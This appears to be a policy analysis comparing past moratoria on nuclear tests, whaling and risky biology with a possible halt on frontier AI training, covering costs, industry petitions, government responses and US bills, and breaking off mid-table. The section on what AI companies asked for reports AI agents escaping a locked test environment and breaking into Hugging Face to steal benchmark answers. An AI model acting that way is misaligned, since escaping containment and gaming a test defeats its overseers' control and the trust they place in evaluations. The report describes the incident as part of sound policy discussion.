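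Los Alamos did 35 of these experiments from January 1960, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest release at Los Alamos equaled that of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. The scientists identified a safer version of one weapon, and engineers could modify the stockpile to match it because the laboratory happened to have fully tested that version before the moratorium. In 1966 a bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in one of its bombs went off without a nuclear blast. Thorn and Westervelt write that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times likelier without the modification. For another weapon, the designers had to wait until testing resumed.

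These experiments hardly amounted to cheating. Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos and disliked test bans, say the experiments could contribute almost nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, which the laboratories were then developing. But the United States decided alone and in secret what counted as a test. McCone had warned that if the press learned of the experiments, the Soviets could use the headlines as if full testing had resumed. In August 1961 Kennedy approved raising the limit for laboratory experiments to one ton, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month.

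### Khrushchev's decision

By the summer of 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin. American, British and French troops occupied the western half of the city, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would, in his view, end the troops' right to be there.

On 10 July Khrushchev called his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would soon resume. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note of protest. According to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a chapter of an online history of Sakharov's life, he argued that a return to testing would let the United States improve its own weapons and might do irreparable harm to the disarmament talks. At dinner Khrushchev lectured Sakharov for half an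 hour or more, telling him to leave politics to the politicians and saying that they had to work from a position of strength.

Sixteen days later Khrushchev met John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) records his complaint that designers had accumulated many inventions and were pressing him to let them test. He said the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure and he had resisted it "for the time being", but he had already told the designers they could go ahead.

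After the first explosions, Khrushchev defended the Soviet tests to Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India. On 7 September he complained that France had gone on testing, that Western inspection amounted to spying, that the Soviet Union had held fewer tests than the Western powers, and that the West was refusing to sign a German peace treaty (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961). The day before, he had mentioned the tests alongside military mobilisation and admitted that they made it harder for Kennedy to compromise (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961).

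French tests are a poor explanation for the Soviet Union's return to testing. In May 1961 it threatened to resume if France continued, but an American negotiator pointed out in September that France had not tested since the threat. In his memoirs, Khrushchev blamed pressure from his scientists and the military, and some of them were certainly eager to test. But according to Sakharov, Khrushchev told the scientists that the decision was not open for discussion, then shouted down one who objected.

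Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, thinks the Berlin crisis was the real cause of the collapse, and that Khrushchev judged Kennedy to be weak and wanted to look tough. The Soviet Union had almost no intercontinental missiles in service, while the United States had many times more nuclear weapons, many of them near Soviet borders. A series of huge explosions would quickly make the Soviet Union look stronger and also help its weapon designers. This account fits the dates and what Khrushchev told McCloy, and it explains why Khrushchev wanted the tests to be seen.

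### An open break after hidden preparations

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the American government had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels shortly beforehand. The first bomb went off on 1 September, and the foreword to Ogle's history gives a total of 45 explosions in 65 days. The largest, on 30 October, had a force of 50 megatons (50 million tons of TNT) and remains the biggest nuclear explosion in history.

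Most of these tests took place in the atmosphere, so they could be detected without inspectors, but the Soviet Union had hidden its preparations. The first explosion came only 53 days after the Kremlin meeting, so it is likely that some of the work had begun earlier or that the test sites had stayed close to ready. The 50-megaton bomb took about four months to design and build.

The United States was much less ready. On 8 August the White House had asked for a standby plan for resuming tests. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate end to atmospheric tests. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, four days before Khrushchev rejected the proposal, and the first took place on 15 September. The United States resumed atmospheric testing only in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

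Kennedy announced the atmospheric series in a televised address on 2 March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He conceded that the Soviet tests of the previous autumn had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but he said they had produced substantial gains. He was most concerned about powerful warheads light enough for existing missiles. Fourteen of the tests had been of one megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that range to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the moratorium. Soviet laboratories could now spend two or three years studying the results and preparing the next series, and Kennedy thought that another such series might give them a dangerous lead if the West stood still.

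Kennedy said the Soviet Union had gained useful data and a head start of some months, but not superiority, and that these gains would become dangerous only if the other side failed to respond. His admission that the gains fell short of superiority is more persuasive because he was arguing for his own tests and had a reason to make them sound large.

Some people had suggested that the United States accept another moratorium but stay ready to test in case the Soviets broke it. Kennedy replied that the government had studied this idea and found it impossible. In a free society, he said, it could not keep top scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby for years in case another country broke the agreement. He vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

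The American experience mostly supports him. After the tests stopped in 1958, the United States dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. Less than a year later, when Los Alamos needed people for the hydronuclear experiments, many of its testing experts had already moved to other work. Sakharov's colleagues, by contrast, lived in a closed town behind barbed wire and went where the state sent them.

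Still, Kennedy overstated the case. His laboratories carried out an underground test ten days after he gave permission, helped by the team that Los Alamos had assembled for the hydronuclear work. In January 1963 he delayed some tests during negotiations and said that the country was maintaining its readiness to resume at any time (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). A short pause in an active programme was evidently manageable, but staying ready for large atmospheric tests after years without any was much harder.

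### Inspection, crisis or weak promises?

Better inspection would probably not have stopped Khrushchev from resuming tests in 1961, although Kennedy blamed the lack of it. The system designed in Geneva was meant to detect explosions, and the Soviet Union announced in advance the tests that broke the moratorium. The control posts could not have detected scientists designing a bomb in a closed town. There is also no sign that secret tests caused the collapse. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the December 1959 meeting that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of Soviet underground testing.

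The dispute over inspection contributed indirectly to the collapse by preventing a treaty. It also kept American officials worried that the Soviets were testing while the United States was not. In July 1961 McCloy told Khrushchev that the United States could not go on for long without confidence that the Soviets were not testing. If Khrushchev had waited, Kennedy might have resumed testing first.

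The weakness of the promises is another possible cause. A treaty would have made Khrushchev's decision harder, since he would have had to withdraw from a formal agreement or violate it. But the moratorium lasted 14 months under Eisenhower's fixed-term suspension and another 20 months after the suspension expired. If legal form had been decisive, testing should have resumed in January 1960. Khrushchev also told McCloy that public opinion might condemn him for breaking his pledge, but that the defence of his country was dearer to him.

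The security crisis over Berlin, together with the prospect of military gains from testing, best explains why the moratorium collapsed when it did. The confrontation had become far more dangerous since early 1960, while the issues of inspection and legal form had changed little. The two sides also stood to gain unequally from testing. In 1958, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that a test ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages over the Soviet Union. A freeze that preserved this lead gave the Soviet Union a reason to resume testing.

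The three causes also worked together. The Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a motive to resume testing, and the loose declarations let him do so with two days' notice and no treaty to renounce. The declarations were loose because negotiators had failed to agree on inspection. The crisis seems to have been the most important of the three causes. Without it, the moratorium might have survived a while longer despite its other defects, as it had in 1960.

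### The treaty that left out underground tests

In January 1959 McCone proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until experts solved the problem of detecting them. Dulles told him this was politically impossible. Eisenhower offered a version of McCone's proposal that April, but Khrushchev rejected it because he wanted a comprehensive ban. The United States proposed a limited ban in 1961 and 1962, again without success.

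In the summer of 1962 Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafted a limited treaty as an alternative to a comprehensive one. On 27 August the Americans and British offered both to the Soviet negotiators, who rejected them. In October the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Afterwards both sides were more eager for a treaty, but they still could not agree on the number of inspections. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and announced a halt to American atmospheric tests. Khrushchev, who had rejected a limited ban until late that spring, now accepted one.

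The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspectors because it did not cover underground tests, which would have required them. The American military chiefs had wanted to keep testing in every environment, but they accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and that the government improved its ability to monitor other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

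The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, even though France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests for years. This is further evidence that the French tests did not drive Khrushchev to resume testing in 1961. But the treaty's survival is weak evidence that a legally binding agreement lasts longer than an informal one, because the treaty also restricted its members much less than the moratorium had. They could still develop new weapons through underground tests, which cost more but became routine.

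## Do other moratoria fit the pattern?

Underground nuclear testing continued after the 1963 treaty, but the major powers gave that up too in the 1990s. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026). Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop when the Americans did.

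This second halt is a fairer check on the five factors than whaling or the first test moratorium, because the factors came from those two cases. It involves the same weapons as the 1958 halt and some of the same governments, and it has lasted about ten times as long.

### The second halt to nuclear testing

The nuclear test moratorium of the 1990s began with domestic pressure. A protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests, pushed Moscow to close the test site there and announce a one-year halt in October 1991. American campaigners then persuaded members of Congress to propose a matching halt. According to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), it passed in September 1992 despite the objections of President George H. W. Bush, who signed it as part of a larger spending bill and vowed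 to rescind it. Bush lost the election that November, and Bill Clinton extended the halt.

Negotiators meant the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 to make the halt in nuclear testing permanent. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). In the meantime, signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and each of the five major nuclear powers has declared its own moratorium. The legal basis for the halt is firmer than in 1960, when only pledges remained, but the treaty's inspectors cannot start work until it takes effect.

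The biggest change since 1958 was how much designers could learn from a test. During the first moratorium, they were still learning to make powerful warheads light enough for missiles. By the end of 1992, the United States had carried out 1,030 tests. Instead of further explosions, its laboratories now rely on old test data, computer simulation and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

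The Senate doubted that this programme, called stockpile stewardship, would work. In 1999 it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 after a short, partisan debate about the programme and the unfinished monitoring network. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, says the programme and the network have both since done better than expected. The secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country does not need to resume testing. Stewardship probably also weakened the opposition, since it gave weapons scientists serious work to do during a halt, which Kennedy had thought impossible.

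The monitoring network is now more than 90 per cent complete. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, says it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In late 1959 the threshold for underground blasts was 20,000 tonnes, 40 times as high.

Better detection matters more because countries can learn some things from small tests but not others. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences compared tests of different sizes, and its findings for countries with long testing experience are below. The "first stage" is the fission explosion that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

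| Size of test | Could a country hide it? | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 tonnes | Probably | Whether a weapon is safe in an accident; whether a very weak fission bomb would work |
| 0.1 to 10 tonnes | Probably | Whether a slightly stronger fission bomb would work |
| 10 tonnes to 1–2 kilotons | In some circumstances | Whether a compact weapon of that size works; part of the design of a first stage |
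| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Unlikely | Full development of some first stages and small hydrogen bombs |
| Over 20 kilotons | No | Full development of new kinds of hydrogen bomb |

A country would learn little from most of the tests it could hide. With explosions between about ten tonnes and the network's detection limit of 500 tonnes, however, an experienced country might secretly do some useful work on a weapon's first stage. The current dispute between the United States and China is about explosions of roughly that size.

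### Strains on the halt

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of them had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They also had little or no testing experience, so they had far more to learn from tests than the five older nuclear powers did. Pakistan tested within weeks of India, as one might expect of a neighbour that felt threatened. The five older powers did not resume testing in response, and India and Pakistan soon declared their own moratoria.

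In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russian officials said this only matched the United States, which had never ratified it, and that Russia would not test unless the Americans did. Satellite images that autumn showed new construction at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites.

The more serious challenge came on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He told a television interviewer that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the order meant tests without a nuclear explosion. Putin told his military to prepare options for resuming nuclear tests, while China said it would keep its moratorium.

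In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China had used decoupling, the muffling technique that Teller had warned about. China called the charges "outright lies". Floyd's organisation had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but they were far too weak for it to determine their cause. If the treaty had been in force, other countries could have asked for an inspection.

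An American official said that month that "equal basis" meant a response to China and Russia, not a return to huge atmospheric tests, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. A Hoover Institution analysis infers that the United States would test up to the yields it attributes to those two countries. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) defends the order and cites official allegations of Chinese and Russian testing.

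The technical case for American tests is weak even if those allegations are true. Rusten notes that the United States and Russia hold the most data from past explosions, so they would lose most if everyone resumed testing, while China would arguably gain most. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists similarly expected other countries to follow a full American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States would also need at least 18 months to prepare a simple demonstration, and 36 months or more for a large test that produced useful data.

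But governments sometimes want a nuclear explosion for its political effect. In May 2020 officials in the first Trump administration discussed using a "rapid test" to pressure Russia and China in arms talks, much as Khrushchev had wanted his explosions to be seen. They did not go ahead. A president who tried it now would face organised opposition at home. Nevada's legislature voted unanimously in 2025 to support the moratorium, and 75 per cent of Americans backed it in a 2024 survey.

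In early December 2026, the halt in nuclear testing still seems to be holding. Exchange Monitor (2026) found no line for nuclear weapons testing in the administration's budget request for 2027. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) says the aim was to improve detection of decoupled tests. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report that the United States and China have been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

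In mid-November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that Moscow was keeping its moratorium, and he threatened a response if the Americans resumed testing, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). Four days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

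### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

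The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place seven months later at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines. It loosened them over the following years as the hazards seemed smaller than biologists had feared.

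The pause held even though nobody inspected laboratories. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorsteinson suggests that it held because the field was small and mostly American, the pause lasted only a few months, and the scientists expected their research to resume. Academic biologists also earn credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to admit it or forgo the credit.

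None of this applied to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which went on splicing DNA, as Thorsteinson notes. Its scientists tried to make the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, although Berg had asked biologists in his letter to defer experiments of that type. They did not need to publish, and their government expected a military advantage. The Soviet military had never agreed to the pause, but its programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. Neither the pause, which delayed academics by a few months, nor the treaty stopped people who wanted the technology for weapons.

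### The pause on making viruses more dangerous

In this debate, gain-of-function research means making a pathogen more dangerous or contagious in order to study it. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 a run of accidents at American government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, revived the debate.

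That October the White House suspended new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. The suspension would last until the government adopted a policy on such research. Officials also asked scientists to pause work that already had funding. The measure halted 21 projects, and the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

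A funder knows which projects it pays for, so this pause was easy to enforce on funded work, but it did not bind private companies or foreign governments. Scientists disagreed about it publicly. Some called for a halt until experts had weighed the risks, while others argued that the work helped countries prepare for pandemics.

In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and the US health department began reviewing proposals for experiments that might create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. The government had done what it said it would do before restarting, but it had not settled which experiments should be covered. In 2016 the NIH had decided that the pause did not apply to coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan, China. After the Covid-19 pandemic began in that city, critics argued that the pause should have applied to them.

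The pandemic also changed the politics. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy for such work elsewhere and suspended its federal funding until they did. They missed the deadline. The scientific arguments had changed little since 2014, but the coalition in favour of restrictions had become much stronger.

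### Technologies that nobody built

Formal moratoria are announced and dated. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has been collecting less conspicuous examples of governments and inventors delaying or abandoning a technology. He counted about 160 candidate cases but cautioned that many needed much more investigation.

He described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest the Soviet Union tested, was never built.

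Maas warns that people easily miss such cases. They remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, while an abandoned proposal gets little mention or leaves no public record. When a record does survive, people tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. Restraint may therefore be more common than the few famous moratoria suggest.

Maas's list could also mislead in the other direction, since people drop many projects for ordinary reasons. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Cancelling something expensive that works badly is weak evidence that a government could give up something that works well. Many of the cases also involve only one or two countries, so they cannot show how well a shared restraint holds up when a rival breaks it.

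Maas's tentative findings fit two of the five factors. He thinks restraint came more easily when the payoff was distant and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and when the public disliked the technology. He also thinks it came more easily when a single institution controlled the work, which is not one of the five factors.

### How well did the factors do?

| | Whaling, since 1986 | Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 |
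|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of compliance** | Low: most members had no whaling industry | High: it delayed new warheads | Low: simulation and old data replace most tests | Low: a few months' delay | Medium: high for a few laboratories, nil for most |
| **Verifiability** | Medium: ships are visible, but whalers had misreported catches | Medium: good in the air, poor underground | High above 500 tonnes, poor below | Low: no inspections | High for federal grants, low for other work |
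| **Security stakes** | None: whales have no military value | High: Berlin and the missile race | High: the arsenals still deter rivals | Low for academics, high for Soviet weapons scientists | Low: mainly a question of public health |
| **Defection payoff** | Low: small markets for whale meat | High: better warheads and a show of strength | Low for the United States and Russia, higher for newcomers and perhaps China | Low for academics, high for Soviet weapons scientists | Low: mostly scientific credit |
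| **Domestic coalitions** | For keeping it in most countries | For ending it: weapons laboratories and armed forces | Mostly for keeping it: Congress in 1992, the public since | For ending it under safety rules | Divided, then for new restrictions after Covid-19 |
| **Outcome** | Ossified | Unravelled | In force but under strain | Lifted by decision | Lifted by decision; new restrictions in 2025 |

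Anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, which may bias the close calls. The defection payoff fits the outcomes best. It was high in the one moratorium that collapsed and low for most of the parties in the other four. It also helps explain who stayed outside a restraint, since India, Pakistan and North Korea had the most to learn from testing, and Soviet weapons scientists expected a military gain from gene splicing. It explains threats less well. China may have more to gain from new nuclear tests than the United States or Russia, but those two have made most of the threats to test.

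The cost of compliance points the same way as the payoff in almost every case, so five cases cannot show whether it matters separately.

Security stakes alone don't reliably predict whether a moratorium will last. They stayed high for the United States and Russia through the invasion of Ukraine and the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, yet neither openly resumed nuclear testing. High stakes seem most dangerous to a moratorium when breaking it would also bring a large military or political gain, as it did in 1961.

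Verifiability also doesn't reliably predict how a moratorium ends. The biologists' pause had no inspections and ended in an orderly way, and Khrushchev broke the nuclear test moratorium openly, announcing his tests in advance. But the dispute over the 2020 tremors shows that a gap in monitoring can give a government a reason to leave a moratorium, whether or not anyone cheated.

Domestic coalitions explain the timing of several decisions, including the American test halt in 1992 and the new limits on virus research in 2025. They are hard to use for prediction, because a coalition's strength is easiest to judge once it has won. They also matter less where one leader can shout down his critics, as Khrushchev did.

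None of the five factors separates a halt that becomes entrenched from one that ends on purpose. Most of the people involved in whaling and recombinant DNA research had little to lose and little to gain, yet the whaling halt has lasted 40 years and the DNA halt lasted seven months. The clearest difference is who could end them. At Asilomar, the scientists who had asked for the pause could settle the terms for lifting it in a few days, and the White House tied its funding pause to a policy that its own officials would write. Lifting the whaling ban takes three-quarters of the votes cast by dozens of governments, and bringing the test-ban treaty into force takes ratification by all 44 named countries.

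## What would an AI halt cost, and who would defend it?

The moratoria that lasted required little sacrifice from most of the people they bound. The first nuclear test moratorium required more, but mainly from a few laboratories and the armed forces. A halt on frontier AI training would interrupt one of the largest investment booms in American history, and much of the public owns shares in the companies involved.

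### The money at stake

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020. In 2026 they will probably spend more than $800 billion, which exceeds the cash their operations bring in, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The paper projects that American data centres and their equipment will absorb about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway and highway booms took.

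A halt would cost the economy much less than that, because companies that stopped building data centres could spend the money on something else. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what the boom has added. Construction and equipment have raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, since most of the investment goes on imports. Rising share prices have also encouraged people to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. In the model, losing both the investment and the share-price gains would roughly reverse this increase, but more quickly. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI and warns that this is just one model.

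The consultancy Capital Economics also thinks a fall in AI investment would slow American growth without causing a recession, as long as demand for AI services stays firm. Its economist Neil Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

Debt could make a sudden halt more painful than these estimates suggest. Van Nieuwerburgh describes builders turning to leases, private loans and special-purpose companies, which add debt and make it harder to see who would bear a loss. A halt would also affect ordinary savers through the stock market. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the market's value depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American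 wealth is held in those shares.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48 per cent on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Its technology sector fell 1.67 per cent. These falls may hint at how investors would react to a halt, but oil prices and bond yields had also risen, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so the essay was probably not the only cause.

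The chip designer Nvidia lost more than 3 per cent that day, but Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet gained. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors had begun to separate the companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. The essay proposed something much milder than a halt, so this is only weak evidence that some of the biggest spenders might tolerate a halt if it bound their rivals too.

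### Stopping training without switching AI off

A halt on training more capable models would let companies keep selling their existing models. Switching those off too would be a different and far more expensive policy.

| | Stop training more capable models | Switch off existing models too |
|---|---|---|
| **Company revenue** | Continues, though rivals may catch up and cut prices | Mostly disappears |
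| **Data centres** | Less new building; existing ones still run models for customers | Many stand idle |
| **Share prices** | Fall as far as they depended on better models | Fall much further |
| **Medicine and science** | Gains that need better models arrive later | Researchers also lose tools they use now |

Capital Economics' condition, that demand for AI services stays firm, is plausible in the first column but impossible in the second. Some companies might even earn more for a while because they would save the cost of developing the next model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters by September. But its investors are paying for much more than today's sales. Karpf notes that the company has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. It could hardly reach a market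 that large with its current models.

The largest harm from a halt might not appear in these figures. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, many people would die during a long halt who could have been saved. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, and existing models would deliver some of the benefits during a halt, but even a small chance that he is right matters a great deal.

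This loss depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, so he is willing to accept some delay. A halt that became entrenched would be harder to justify. The whaling ban became cheaper to keep as the industry shrank, whereas an AI halt could deprive people of more each year. Yet the patients who missed a cure would not know who they were, so they would be unlikely to organise against the halt.

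### What the AI companies asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competitive pressure was too strong for any company or country to slow down alone.

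By 2 August the petition had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to slow down later, with an outside party confirming that everyone else was slowing down too.

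Amodei went further in his September essay. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
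2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

He stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how he ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, followed by testing models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a full pause.

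Altman replied that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He accepted that development should be slower than it could be but expected progress to remain rapid. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the risks as overblown.

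In November Amodei outlined legislation based on his plan. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post about the outline, that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The critic Häggström (2026) considers that wait hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

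These leaders would be uncertain allies of a halt. They support restraint that lets them keep training, and many would lose money and influence under a rule that stopped them. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

### How governments replied

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen. The next day he spoke to Huang by phone in front of a conference audience and called the warnings "a hoax".

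David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. If the companies' unreleased models frightened them, he wrote, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also suspected that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that a company can act alone, as OpenAI had already done after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic did in November. But he does not address the petition's main complaint, that a company which holds back for long may lose its place to a less careful one.

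On 29 September the White House brought the companies together to sign a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia endorsed "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the document "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done. The accord depends on the goodwill of those who made it, as the nuclear pledges of 1960 did.

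China's government was hostile for a different reason. Amodei had also asked the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. His objection is serious because an American lead also gave the Soviet Union a reason to abandon the test moratorium.

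The United States and China have still managed some cooperation. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Britain's prime minister has been more welcoming than Trump and has called for a G20 deal in 2027, but such a deal could fall well short of a halt.

### Congress and competition law

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer compares the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

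| Proposal | Main provisions | How close it comes to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator and evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | The government could block individual dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | It controls release more directly than training |
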